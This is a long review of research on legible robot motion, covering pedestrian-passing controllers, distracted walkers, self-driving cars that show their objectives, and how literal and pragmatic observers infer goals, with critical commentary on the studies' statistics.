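Social Momentum comes from a 2018 paper of the same name by Mavrogiannis, Thomason and Knepper, one of whom also worked on the 2026 version. They argued that a robot among pedestrians should communicate how it intends to avoid a collision, because people can infer little from its final position about how they will have to move. The 2026 version uses angular momentum, which measures how two walkers turn about the point midway between them. Seen from above, two people who both keep right turn anticlockwise about that point, and two who both keep left turn clockwise. The direction of the turn gives the passing side, and a larger angular momentum means that the side is clearer.

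### Why signalling the destination leaves no room to pass

A small calculation shows the problem with the destination controller. Suppose the robot is in the middle of the hallway, 2.9 metres from each end, and C is path length in metres. The points representing the passing sides lie 0.7 metres to the left and right of the robot's endpoint. The robot moves one metre, either straight ahead or at 45 degrees to the right.

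| | Probability of the robot's true end | Probability that it will pass on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 45 degrees to the right | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Turning right makes the robot's passing side clearer but its destination less clear, because it makes less progress towards the end of the hallway it is heading for. A reward for making the destination legible therefore favours driving straight at the pedestrian. She has known the destination since the robot set off, but the reward doesn't account for this because the robot's model initially assigns equal probability to both ends.

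This fits the hallway results. The destination controller produced narrow paths along the middle, and people complained that the robot "ignored my location". They also rated it more likely to bump into them than Social Momentum or the adaptive-side controller, and more mentally and physically demanding.

This motion was a legible signal of the robot's destination, and it had a high legibility score when it was least useful to the pedestrian.

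### When the encounter settled

The researchers could not observe a pedestrian's belief directly, so they looked for signs of it in how people moved. At each moment, they calculated how close the person and the robot would come if both kept their current velocity. They then found the moment from which this predicted distance stayed at 0.8 metres or more, and measured the time from then until the closest approach. They also estimated what share of the avoidance came from the robot by comparing each change in its velocity with what would have happened without it.

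People rated the robot's competence and their own discomfort on nine-point scales after each set of crossings.

| Controller | Time from settled clearance to closest approach | Robot's share of the avoidance | Competence | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 1.63 s | 23% | 5.75 | 2.52 |
| Adaptive side | 1.16 s | 19% | 5.66 | 2.30 |
| Fixed side | 1.22 s | 18% | 5.05 | 2.95 |
| No legibility term | 0.28 s | 14% | 5.05 | 2.53 |
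| Destination | 0.08 s | 9% | 4.62 | 3.09 |

When the clearance settled, the person and the robot were still about 2.3 metres apart under Social Momentum, but almost level with each other under the destination controller. All three passing-side controllers did significantly better on this measure than the other two, and Social Momentum did significantly better than all the others. The ranking stayed the same when the researchers changed the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 or 1.0 metres.

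People also walked more smoothly, with lower average acceleration, when the robot signalled a passing side than when it used either the destination controller or the one without a legibility term. They rated Social Momentum and the adaptive-side controller significantly more competent than the other three, but rated the fixed-side controller no better than the one that did not signal.

The timing measure is suggestive, but it doesn't directly measure inference. The researchers added it after seeing the questionnaire results, so they had not predicted these differences. The robot can also increase the predicted distance just by moving aside, even if the person has understood nothing. Social Momentum made the widest and earliest moves to the side, which must have contributed to its lead. But people did at least 77 percent of the avoiding with every controller, so most of the clearance came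 from their own movements.

The questionnaire asked people how far they agreed with the statement "I was quickly and accurately able to tell where the robot wants to go", and their ratings did not differ significantly between the five controllers. Taken literally, the statement is about the destination, which was obvious with every controller. We should expect similar ratings if the destination controller failed because people already knew where the robot was going. But this also means the study has no direct evidence that people inferred the passing side sooner. They might have responded to the space that opened up beside the robot without thinking about its intent.

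### Signalling a side or politely making room

A robot that moves to one side early shows the pedestrian how it will pass, but it also gets out of her way. She might like the robot because she understands its motion or because she finds it considerate. These explanations are particularly hard to separate for the adaptive-side controller, which leaves her the side she seems to prefer.

The researchers chose the fixed-side controller's side at random, and it could not adapt to the person's preference. Even so, clearance settled 0.94 seconds earlier than with the controller that had no legibility term, and people walked more smoothly. Committing to a side early therefore seems to help even if the robot doesn't pick the side that suits the pedestrian.

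The controller that adapted to the pedestrian's preference was rated higher for competence and lower for discomfort than the fixed-side controller. One person said the fixed-side robot "didn't adapt to my walking style". The time the encounter took to settle did not differ significantly between the two controllers (1.16 and 1.22 seconds). Early commitment may therefore explain most of the improvement in how people moved, while adapting to their preference may explain most of the improvement in how they judged the robot.

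Social convention alone does not explain the best controllers' success. Across all encounters, 69 percent ended with the person and the robot passing on the conventional side. The rate was 81 percent with the destination controller and 76 percent with no legibility term, but people rated these two among the worst. With the fixed-side controller, the rate was only about half, as one would expect if the robot's random choice nearly always decided the side.

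That result doesn't show how the robot's choice determined which side the person took. In a hallway 2 metres wide, a robot on one side leaves a person little choice but to take the other. She may have read its early turn as a signal, or simply walked where there was room. Because the robot chose its side at random, it wasn't extending the courtesy of leaving her the side she prefers, but it was still courteous enough to move over in good time.

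The robot's observer model also errs by giving both sides the same prior probability, despite the convention. In the calculation above, a turn to the right raised the probability of that side from 0.50 to 0.60. Suppose the pedestrian instead starts with a probability of 0.76 for the conventional side, which is how often people took it when the robot did not signal. If the robot turns towards the unconventional side, her probability for that side rises only from 0.24 to 0.32. The robot's model predicts that she favors the correct side when she still expects the other one.

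Bastarache, Nielsen and Smith (2023), in *On Legible and Predictable Robot Navigation in Multi-Agent Environments*, provide a way to correct this. Their planner draws a line through the pedestrian at right angles to the robot's route. It treats the parts of the line to her left and right as candidate goals, and the part she occupies as a third, which represents a collision. These regions move with her, so the robot can update its signal as she walks. The side on which people customarily pass can have a larger prior, but its value would need to be set locally because conventions differ between countries.

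The planner also signals only when the passing side is ambiguous. In simulated encounters where the robot and the pedestrian were not on a collision course, it drove straight to its goal, while Social Momentum left the direct path to make a passing side clearer. The hallway studies could not show this disadvantage of Social Momentum because every encounter was head-on.

People also judge how a robot makes room, apart from what it signals. Senft, Satake and Kanda (2022), in *Would You Mind Me if I Pass by You?*, varied two features of how a robot let people pass in a narrow corridor. The 23 participants preferred it to rotate its body as they crossed, and they rated a sliding motion as warmer. A legibility score based only on the passing side would not capture these differences. Ikeda, Higger and colleagues propose that legibility, perceived safety and social norms overlap and affect one another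 in robot navigation.

An experiment could separate these factors better by varying them independently, as Goyal and colleagues suggest for legibility and social norms. The planner in *Legible and Proactive Robot Planning* (Geldenbott and Leung, 2024) already has separate terms for two of them. One encourages the robot to turn early to show how it will pass, and the other prevents an unfair split of the effort to avoid a collision. Researchers could keep the robot's share of the effort constant and change only how early it turns.

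### What inattention does to the model

Goyal and colleagues divide C by a number λ, which is higher for a distracted pedestrian. In the hallway calculation, the turn to the right gives that side a probability of 0.60 if λ is 1, but 0.55 if λ is 2. The walls limit how much stronger signalling can help. The two points that stand for the passing sides are 1.4 metres apart, so the distances to them cannot differ by more than that. This means the probability of the correct side cannot exceed 0.80 if λ is 1, or 0.67 if λ is 2.

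A robot that knows a pedestrian is distracted may signal more or less strongly, depending on what it maximises. If it needs to reach a fixed probability, doubling λ doubles the difference in cost that its motion has to create. The hallway controllers instead weigh a reward for probability against safety and progress, and doubling λ halves the reward for the first small turn. The robot might therefore turn less for a distracted person than for an attentive one, unless the designer also increases the weight on legibility.

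λ is also a crude way to describe distraction, because it weakens all the evidence equally. Someone who looks up from her phone after two seconds has missed the first part of the motion, but may interpret the rest perfectly well. For her, a field-of-view model that leaves out the unseen part would be more accurate.

### Walking, listening and answering questions

For the second study, Goyal and colleagues recruited 45 new people. Participants walked up and down the hallway while listening to a passage through earbuds at 90 words per minute and answering questions about it on a phone. The robot used one of three controllers: Social Momentum, the adaptive-side controller or the controller without a legibility term.

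The task did distract people. They rated its mental demand at 8.58 on a 21-point scale, compared with 4.14 in the first study, and walked more slowly, at 0.96 metres per second instead of 1.11. But 91 percent of them answered every question correctly. The researchers take this as evidence that the task distracted people, since it shows they were doing it, but it may also mean that the task left them enough attention for the robot. The researchers acknowledge that the robot's low speed probably helped too, because people could concentrate on listening without fear of a collision.

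Signalling still helped people move smoothly. Their average acceleration was significantly lower with Social Momentum than with no legibility term. It was also lower with the adaptive-side controller, but not significantly. However, people no longer distinguished between the controllers in their ratings.

The researchers had expected legible motion to help distracted people more than attentive ones, but they found no evidence that distraction changed the effect of any controller on any measure. The benefit may still have differed between the groups, because a comparison of two groups of 45 could miss a moderate difference. In an exploratory analysis, Social Momentum's advantage in smoothness was larger among people who walked faster, but the test for whether this pattern differed with distraction was not significant.

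The comparison is also weaker because the data for attentive pedestrians came from the first study, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to walk with or without the listening task. The first group had also tried five controllers, including the unpopular destination controller, while the second group tried only three. People often rate things by comparison, so the first group may have found the good controllers more impressive after trying a bad one. This could partly explain the loss of differences in the ratings, which the researchers link to divided attention.

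The timing results are harder to explain:

| Controller | Attentive pedestrians | Distracted pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 1.63 s | 2.35 s |
| Adaptive side | 1.16 s | 1.78 s |
| No legibility term | 0.28 s | 0.81 s |

The controllers kept their order under distraction, and all the differences between them were significant. But with every controller, the clearance settled earlier for distracted people. If the measure reflected only how soon people inferred the passing side, distraction would have made them infer it faster, which is hard to believe. Slower walking would lengthen the times by about 12 percent, far less than the observed increase. The measure therefore reflects more than inference; distracted people may have followed different paths from the start, or the two groups may have differed in some other way.

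The participants in the two studies were 22 and 24 years old on average, and most came from a setting where robots are familiar. They rated their knowledge of robotics above the middle of the scale. An older person or a hospital visitor might notice the same signal later, or stop walking when they see the robot.

### Responding to a pedestrian who isn't looking

Although λ motivated the second study, the robot never estimated it. The same controllers were used with attentive and distracted people, without adjusting to either. Social Momentum, which worked best, does not use λ, because it rewards angular momentum instead of the probability of a goal. The study therefore shows that motion planned without regard to distraction can still help distracted people, but not whether λ describes them correctly or whether a robot would do better by estimating it.

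A robot might also need to change when it signals if the observer is inattentive. The legibility score gives more weight to early motion, and the fixed-side and adaptive-side controllers do the same within each three-second plan. Taylor (2024), in *Goal-Expressive Movement for Social Navigation*, tested early against late signalling with a robot that drove between six goals while 32 people watched, with and without a distracting task. When the robot first had to cross an area where its goal was bound to be ambiguous, signalling later kept people confident of the right goal for longer than trying to signal early. This was true whether or not they were distracted, so the layout of the goals seems to have mattered more than attention. The result may not apply to a four-second hallway encounter, where a late signal leaves the pedestrian no time to use it.

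Tadano, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Efficient Navigation Considering Texting Pedestrians via Attention-Aware Cost-map Tuning*, built a robot that estimates whether a pedestrian is paying attention and gives her more room if she isn't. A camera tracks 33 points on her body, and a classifier decides from her posture whether she is attentive or texting. It was right for 58 of 61 test images. The robot then keeps a margin of 0.3 metres around the predicted path of an attentive person and 0.5 metres around that of a texting one. It relies less on the texting pedestrian to get out of the way, but doesn't try to make its signal clearer to her.

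Twelve graduate students walked towards this robot in a corridor, sometimes while texting. On a seven-point scale, they rated its motion smoother than that of a robot that predicted their path but always used the wide margin (4.89 against 4.14). Tadano and colleagues conclude that responding to a pedestrian's attention improved people's impressions. However, both robots gave texting pedestrians the same 0.5-metre margin, and the adaptive robot differed only in giving attentive people a narrower one. The study therefore can't show that giving texting people more room improved the ratings. The statistical test also assumes that the three sets of ratings came from separate groups, although the same 12 people gave all of them.

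## A self-driving car that shows what it values: people who infer only roughly

A robot that gives texting pedestrians a wider margin is trading speed for safety. Someone who knows how a robot weighs the two can predict what it will do in unfamiliar situations. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, give the example of a self-driving car that has to change lanes before a turn. It brakes suddenly and merges behind another car because its objective gives safety far more weight than efficiency. The braking may frighten a passenger who doesn't know this and so doesn't expect it.

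The car's objective is the set of weights it puts on things like speed and closeness to other cars. In the earlier cases, the robot's model assumed that the observer already had a cost function C in mind and used it to infer the goal. Here the observer knows the goal, such as moving into the right lane, and has to infer the weights in C. The people who learned how HERB moves had a similar task, but they watched it reach for points on a fixed grid. Huang and colleagues let the car choose the situations in which people see it. The car drives in each one as its objective requires, without exaggerating, so it can convey its weights only by choosing which situations people see.

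Some situations reveal much more about a car's driving style than others. On an empty road, an aggressive car and a defensive one both stay in their lane and drive at the speed limit. If another car occupies the lane they need to enter, the aggressive car may speed up and cut in while the defensive one brakes. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) reports a similar contrast in a study where people had to tell a calm driving style from a dynamic one. All 32 participants succeeded when there was a pedestrian, but seven made mistakes when there was none.

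### Recovering an objective from behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a machine to earn as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward, or objective, that would explain observed behaviour. Roboticists often use it to let machines learn from people, but Huang and colleagues use it to model a person learning from a robot. As with HERB's reaches, many objectives can explain the same behaviour (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

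The modelled person starts with a probability for each candidate objective and updates it after every example:

P(objective | examples) ∝ P(objective) · Π P(example | objective)

The car first picks the situation that would most raise the probability a person assigns to its true objective. It then keeps adding the next most useful one until it has ten or no further example would help. The model treats each example as ordinary driving, although the car picked it to teach.

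The examples the car shows therefore depend on P(example | objective). In the exact observer model, this probability is 1 if the path the observer sees is the best possible one under that objective, and 0 otherwise. A single example rules out every objective that would have produced even a slightly different path. This suits a computer with precise measurements, but a person can't see a car's exact position or work out the best path for every objective.

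Huang and colleagues therefore built rough observer models, in which a path only has to be close to the best one. They varied how the person updates her beliefs. She may eliminate an objective if its best path is farther than some threshold from the path she saw. Or she may reweight it gradually:

P(example | objective) ∝ exp(−sharpness · distance)

The paper writes the sharpness as λ. A higher λ here means that the person draws stronger conclusions, the reverse of its meaning in the hallway studies.

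They also varied what "distance" means:

- Distance in reward is how much worse the observed path is than the best one, judged by the candidate objective.
- Distance in space is the average distance between the two paths, comparing the car's state on each at the same moments.
- Distance in strategy is zero if both paths do the same kind of thing, such as merging in front of the other car, and infinite if they don't.

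Elimination and reweighting give the same result when distance is measured by strategy, so there are five different rough models. Reweighting by reward closely resembles the observer model for legible motion, in which a goal becomes less probable the more of a detour the motion would be on the way to it. The driving study therefore also tests whether people reason this way when they infer objectives.

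### One demonstration and five possible objectives

Suppose the car has to merge in front of another car. A wide gap is safer but takes more effort to create, so the car minimises C = w ÷ gap + gap, where the gap is in metres and w is the weight on safety. C is lowest when the gap is √w. The observer considers five objectives equally likely, with best gaps of 8, 10, 11, 12 and 20 metres. The car's true objective is the one with a best gap of 10 metres.

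In the first situation, the other car is so far back that all five objectives favour merging in front of it. The self-driving car does so and leaves a gap of 10 metres. The table shows the observer's beliefs afterwards under four of the models. The threshold for elimination in space is 2 metres, and for simplicity the distance is the difference between the gaps.

| Preferred gap | Exact | Elimination in space | Reweighting by reward, sharpness 1 | Strategy |
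|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m | 0 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 10 m (true) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 11 m | 0 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 12 m | 0 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 20 m | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

A car with the exact model stops demonstrating here, because the modelled observer has nothing left to learn. But a person who rules out objectives by distance in space still has four left, and these lead to different choices in other situations. Suppose there is room for a gap of only 5 metres in front of the other car, and falling in behind it costs 27 under every objective. Squeezing in front costs 17.8 if the car's preferred distance is 8 metres and 25 if it is 10, so in both cases the car would squeeze in. If its preferred distance is 11 or 12 metres, it would fall in behind, so the person can only guess what the car will do.

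If the car had shown her this second situation, she could have discarded the objectives that prefer 11 and 12 metres, even if she noticed only which strategy the car used, because merging in front looks very different from merging behind.

The sharpness determines how roughly the observer infers. With a sharpness of 100 in the first situation, the true objective gets a probability above 0.99, almost as in the exact model. With a sharpness of 0.01, that probability stays near 0.20 and the demonstration teaches her almost nothing.

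Huang and colleagues chose the sharpness or threshold for each model by trying values from 0.00001 to 100,000, rather than estimating it from people's answers. They kept the value that made the car show the largest number of different examples, as long as the examples raised the probability of the true objective by at least 0.1. They reasoned that people can learn from examples but need more than one or two.

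### The driving study

The simulated car drove on a three-lane highway with one other car, in 21,216 possible situations. Most were uninformative because the other car didn't affect what it did. The informative ones were of three kinds, each with two strategies:

- In merging, the car could speed up and enter the right lane in front of the other car, or slow down and enter behind it.
- In braking, it could stay behind a car ahead or change lanes to pass.
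- In tailgating, it could move out of the way of a car behind it or speed up.

The car's objective put weights on closeness to the other car, acceleration, changes from its initial speed, turning and progress towards its goal. People had to learn a single setting of these weights, one that made the car not overly cautious about other cars.

The researchers first tested the examples on simulated observers. Under the exact model, the car showed only one example. Every set of examples, even a random set, worked perfectly for an exact observer, so there would be no need to choose examples carefully if people inferred exactly. Rough observers learned very little from the random set. Examples chosen based on distance in space worked well across different kinds of observer.

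For the main study, the researchers recruited 191 people online and divided them into six groups, one for the exact model and one for each rough model. They excluded 30 who could not name the car's two possible goals afterwards, which left 161. Each person watched the examples for one model, then answered six questions about new situations, one for each strategy in the three informative kinds of situation.

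Each question offered four paths, two for each strategy, and people picked the one that best matched the car's driving style. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and the rating counted as negative if the answer was wrong.

### Why only one rough model helped

People did best with the examples chosen for elimination by distance in space, and significantly better than with the exact model's single example (p = .025). Most of the other rough models did little better than the exact one, even though the car showed more examples under them.

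Distance in space did best overall and distance in reward worst, though the distance measure had only a marginally significant effect (p = .07). That test has 163 degrees of freedom, more than the number of people in the analysis, perhaps because the researchers entered the strategy group twice, once for each kind of updating. They found no significant difference between elimination and reweighting.

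Huang and colleagues suggest that people judge whether a path looks like what an objective would produce, rather than calculating how well it scores under that objective. The strategy model may be too coarse, because a car that merges just behind another makes a different impression from one that leaves plenty of room. Reweighting did very slightly worse than elimination on average, perhaps because people find it easier to remember which objectives are still possible than to track a probability for each one.

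A poorly chosen threshold or sharpness could also explain the result. Either would make even a model of the right form choose unsuitable examples, so the study doesn't rule out reweighting or distance in reward.

The evidence for the winning model is also weaker than its p-value of .025 suggests. The researchers picked it as the best of five after seeing the results, and a simple correction for five comparisons would raise the p-value to about .125. People also saw several examples from the winning model but only one from the exact model. The number of examples had almost no correlation with people's scores (r = .03), so it probably doesn't explain the difference by itself, but the examples also differed in which strategies they showed.

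### Showing every strategy

People learn something from watching a car drive even when it doesn't choose its examples. To measure this, the researchers recruited another 33 people, kept 28, and showed them eight random situations, a set of average informativeness from 1,000 generated at random. People did not learn significantly more from the winning model's examples than from this set (p = .23), and they seemed to learn less from the exact model's single example.

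People's answers depended heavily on which strategies they had seen. Those who saw the car merge in front but never behind tended to conclude that it always merges in front. When the right answer was to merge behind, they did worse than people who had seen neither strategy. The researchers counted examples of the right strategy as helpful and, if there were none, examples of the opposite strategy as harmful. This count correlated strongly with people's scores (r = .83).

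They then made the car show examples of every strategy. Once another example would barely raise the probability of the true objective, the car added examples of strategies it had not yet shown, picking the most informative ones according to the winning model. A second new group saw one random situation for each of the eight strategies, including two strategies for situations where the other car didn't matter. The researchers recruited 63 people for these two groups and kept 53.

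| Examples | Compared with | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Winning rough model | Exact model | .025 |
| Winning rough model | Random situations | .23 |
| Random situations with coverage | Random situations | .159 |
| Winning rough model with coverage | Random situations | .049 |

The winning model with coverage gave the best results and was the only method that significantly beat random situations. The researchers acknowledge that they did not correct this result for multiple comparisons. It also doesn't establish that the model adds anything to coverage, because two methods can fall on opposite sides of the .05 threshold without differing significantly from each other.

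The overall effect of coverage was marginal. The researchers report an F-value of 1.82 with a p-value of .07, but an F-value of 1.82 would give a p-value of about .18. The 1.82 is probably a t-statistic, which would fit the reported p-value.

The correlation with coverage suggests that none of the models fully describes how people generalise. In the worked example, someone who has seen the car merge in front may expect it to do so again without thinking about weights. Huang and colleagues suggest that people may copy what they have seen, or first decide which strategy the car will use and then think about the details.

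### People who imitate instead of inferring

*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people predict an agent's actions by inferring its objective or by imitation, which means expecting it to do what it did in similar situations. The researchers chose one set of examples for each kind of observer in two tasks. In one task, the agent moved around a grid of coloured tiles. In the other, it chose drug treatments for a simulated HIV patient, with the names of the disease and drugs disguised.

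In simulations of the grid task, observers correctly predicted 78 to 100 percent of the test actions when the examples were chosen for their way of reasoning, and 11 to 22 percent when they were not. In the experiment with people, each of the 147 participants saw one set of examples, predicted nine actions and explained how they had decided.

In the treatment task, 78 percent described imitation and only one person described inferring an objective. People predicted correctly 45 percent of the time with examples chosen for imitators, and 33 percent of the time with examples chosen for people who infer objectives (p < .001). Guessing would have given 25 percent.

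In the grid task, 27 percent of people described inferring an objective and 15 percent described imitation, while the other answers were too vague to classify. Both sets of examples led to almost the same accuracy, 38 and 37 percent. People who described inferring an objective were right 66 percent of the time, and those who described imitation 27 percent. The choice of examples made no difference to those who inferred an objective. A wrong observer model did far less harm with real people than in the simulations, partly because even the right model didn't describe them well. Some people thought the agent wanted to reach the middle of the screen, although the instructions said that only the colours mattered.

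In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) found more support for the idea that people infer objectives. Thirty-nine people learned to predict what two simulated robots would do, one of which delivered packages and avoided mud if the detour was short enough. Of the 25 who had to explain their reasoning, 15 mostly referred to costs and trade-offs, and only two mostly copied earlier examples. Those who referred to costs generally made better predictions, though Narayan notes that people who are good at such tasks may be more inclined to reason this way.

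People who talk about costs don't necessarily weigh them exactly. Narayan looked at the mistakes people made in an earlier study that used the same package-robot examples. In one test, most of the wrong answers sent the robot through the mud, as if crossing it cost less than two steps. The rough models of 2017 would represent these people as unsure about the weights, but many seem to have settled on the same wrong ones.

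### Checking what the person has learned

Teachers find out what a student has misunderstood by asking questions. A robot can do this too, so it depends less on having the right observer model from the start.

In *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021) started with the exact model and tried to make its examples easier to understand. They argued that the most informative examples are also the hardest because they depend on fine distinctions, so they tried showing easier examples first, removing clutter and changing as little as possible between scenes. Simpler scenes with visible patterns helped people with difficult questions, but starting with easy examples had no strong effect.

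*Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) replaced the exact model with a rough one. Suppose the package robot's penalty for crossing mud is the same as for taking three steps. If it takes a two-step detour around some mud, the person can infer that the penalty for mud is at least as large as for two steps. The new model gives equal probability to all objectives that fit this inference, and exponentially lower probability to the others the worse they fit. Because it never completely rules out an objective, the model can recover when a person fails a test on something she was supposed to have learned.

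The study recruited 206 people and analysed data from 204. They learned to predict robots' behaviour in two tasks. One group saw only demonstrations, another also took tests with feedback, and a third received extra demonstrations and tests when they made mistakes. The researchers measured regret, which is how much less reward a person's predicted path would earn than the robot's best path.

| | Average regret |
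|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.42 |
| Tests and feedback | 0.29 |
| Tests, feedback and extra teaching | 0.24 |

Regret was 43 percent lower with the full method than with demonstrations alone (p = .027), mostly because of the harder task. The groups saw the same median number of demonstrations and tests, so the gain didn't come from longer teaching. But the demonstrations-only group's demonstrations came from an earlier method that used the exact model, so the benefit of the rough model can't be separated from that of the tests. People's ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly between the groups, so asking people whether they had understood could not have replaced the tests.

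A method in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) also tailors demonstrations to what the user currently believes, but its developers left testing it with people for future work.

These studies support the general conclusion of the 2017 work that a robot should not assume that people infer exactly. None of them repeats the comparison between distance in space, reward and strategy, so the evidence for the winning model still comes from one group of people and one driving style. The later results also suggest that a robot may need to find out whether a person is inferring an objective at all before it estimates how roughly they do so.

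Even people who infer an objective may include something that isn't in it. Huang and colleagues assume that people know which features the car takes into account and only have to learn the weights. But in *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), people watched agents learn by trial and error, and some inferred that an agent was trying to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although safety was not part of its reward. Such an observer might expect the agent to avoid a danger that its objective ignores. A robot whose model covers only the real features could not represent this mistake or choose an example to correct it.

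## Literal and pragmatic observers: which wrong assumption costs more

A legible robot moves to show people its goal, but its observer model describes a literal observer, who doesn't take that intention into account. If a real person notices that the robot is signalling and interprets its motion pragmatically, the model is wrong about how she infers the goal.

An observer can mistake a signal for ordinary behaviour, or ordinary behaviour for a signal. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked which mistake is worse. In their work, the actor is a person and the observer is a robot that uses her behaviour to try to learn what she wants.

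### Reasoning about each other's reasoning

A literal actor pursues her goal without thinking about who is watching, and a literal observer assumes that she does. A pedagogic actor chooses behaviour that will inform a literal observer, and a pragmatic observer assumes that the actor is doing this. Milli and Dragan call a robot that is a pragmatic observer a "pedagogic robot". An actor could then plan for a pragmatic observer, and so on without end. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, note that such models get most of their predictive power from the first few levels.

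People reason like this in conversation. When a friend says she ate some of the pizza, we conclude that some is left. Her statement would be literally true even if she had eaten all of it, but we assume she would have told us if she had.

Persiani and Hellström describe legible planning as second-order reasoning, because the robot has to estimate what the observer thinks the robot's goal is. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, use a similar model for people who teach by demonstration:

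P(path | goal) ∝ P(goal | path)^α

The probability on the right is what a literal observer would assign to the goal after seeing the path. If α is zero, the teacher picks a path at random, and the larger α is, the more reliably she picks the most informative one. Ho and colleagues give the example of someone teaching the concept "even numbers". The examples 2, 2, 2 are as correct as 2, 18, 202, but a learner who sees only 2s will probably think the concept is "the number 2".

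### Grass or pavement

Milli and Dragan give the example of a robot that knows walking on the pavement is fine and has to infer, by watching a person walk, whether walking on the grass is fine too. If the grass is off limits, every walker stays on the pavement. If the grass is fine, a literal walker takes either route equally often, while a pedagogic walker always crosses the grass to show the robot that it is allowed.

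When the walker crosses the lawn, both kinds of observer conclude that the grass is fine. They disagree when she stays on the pavement. Suppose that each observer initially gives "fine" a probability of 1/2. The literal observer expects a walker to choose the pavement half the time if the grass is fine, and always if it is off limits:

P(fine | pavement) = (1/2 · 1/2) ÷ (1/2 · 1/2 + 1/2 · 1) = 1/3

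The pragmatic observer thinks the walker would have crossed the lawn if the grass were fine, so its probability that the grass is fine drops to 0.

If the walker is pedagogic, the literal observer's estimate of 1/3 is too cautious but still moves in the right direction. If she is literal and happens to take the pavement when the grass is fine, the pragmatic observer becomes certain that the grass is not fine. Later evidence cannot correct this error, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from 0.

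The next table compares the four pairings, assuming the grass is fine in half of all cases. The error is the squared probability that the observer assigns to the wrong answer.

| Walker | Observer | Average error | Correct best guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 0 | 100% |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.06 | 100% |
| Literal | Literal | 0.17 | 75% |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 0.25 | 75% |

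Both observers guess "off limits" after seeing the pavement, so they are right equally often. But the pragmatic observer is more certain than it should be, which matters if the robot acts on that certainty.

### Why the ranking holds in general

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairings have this order in every game where the actor and the observer share a payoff U, such as the accuracy of the observer's inference. The proof has three steps:

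- U(pedagogic actor, pragmatic observer) ≥ U(pedagogic actor, literal observer), because the pragmatic observer is the best possible response to a pedagogic actor.
- U(pedagogic actor, literal observer) ≥ U(literal actor, literal observer), because a pedagogic actor does at least as well as a literal one when the observer is literal.
- U(literal actor, literal observer) ≥ U(literal actor, pragmatic observer), because the literal observer is the best possible response to a literal actor.

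Taking a signal for ordinary behaviour therefore never costs more than taking ordinary behaviour for a signal.

The proof requires each observer to have a correct model of the actor it expects and to draw the best possible conclusion from that model. It requires less of the pedagogic actor, who can signal clumsily as long as her signals don't leave a literal observer worse off than ordinary behaviour would.

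The ranking allows ties and does not show how large the differences are. It also doesn't mean that a robot should always be literal, because the better choice depends on what share of people are teaching. In the grass example, the pragmatic observer has the lower average error if more than 60 percent of walkers are pedagogic.

### How people show what they are doing

To test the ranking on real behaviour, Milli and Dragan used demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected for their 2016 paper. Sixty people moved a marker across a grid to a goal worth 10 points. The grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe or lost the player 2 points per step. Everyone played a round with each of the eight possible reward functions.

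The participants knew which colours were safe. Half only had to earn points. The others learned that a partner would watch their moves and use what the moves revealed on a different grid, and that the partner's points would count towards the participant's own bonus.

People who were only doing the task took efficient routes, while those demonstrating it made detours over several safe colours and sometimes went back and forth between them. The demonstrators revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the other group. The two groups did not differ significantly in the points they won.

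In another experiment from the same paper, people showed a partner which of three places on a grid held a reward, a task closer to a robot reaching for one of several bottles. For two of the places, some routes made the goal clearer than others. People who were showing took the clearer routes in an average of 1.82 of 3 rounds, compared with 1.05 for people who were only doing the task. For the third place, the model predicted no difference between the groups, but people who were showing changed direction more often on the way. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people were trying to signal that they were heading directly for it.

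Ho and colleagues also gave the tile demonstrations to a standard learning algorithm that assumes a literal actor. The algorithm learned the true rewards better from people who were showing the task than from people who were only doing it. People's signals therefore helped a literal observer in this experiment, as the second step of the proof requires.

### The literal robot did better even with teachers

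Milli and Dragan's simulated robots watched these demonstrations and picked the most probable of the eight reward functions. The pragmatic robot assumed that people were balancing their own points against how strongly the literal robot would believe in the true reward function. This model of a teacher came from Ho, Littman and colleagues' *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (2018). They had chosen its settings to produce demonstrations like those of the participants.

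The literal robot watching people who were teaching was significantly more accurate than the pragmatic robot watching people who were not, as the theorem predicts. When both watched people who were teaching, the literal robot was slightly but not significantly more accurate, whereas the theorem predicts that the pragmatic robot would be more accurate. Milli and Dragan show these accuracies in a chart without printing the numbers.

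The pragmatic robot did better than the literal one when simulated teachers who followed the model exactly replaced the people. The problem therefore had to come from how real teachers differ from the model.

Milli and Dragan suspected that some people in the teaching group were behaving literally. The literal model was the better description for 89.7 percent of the people who were only doing the task, but the pedagogic model was the better description for only 70.0 percent of those who were teaching. They then simulated groups of teachers who mixed the two kinds of behaviour:

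| Simulated teachers | Pragmatic robot's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 70 percent pedagogic, the rest literal | 90% |
| Everyone equally likely to make a pedagogic or a literal move at each step | 97% |
| Everyone mixes the two to the degree estimated for a real participant | 90% |

The literal robot's accuracy hardly changed in any of these simulations. Judging by the last two rows, differences between people seem to do more harm than a moderate amount of literal behaviour spread evenly across everyone.

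This explains only part of the result. Even at 90 percent, the pragmatic robot would have been more accurate than the literal one, so real teachers must also have differed from the model in other ways. Milli and Dragan did not identify these differences, and they regard robustness to such differences as the main reason to prefer a literal robot.
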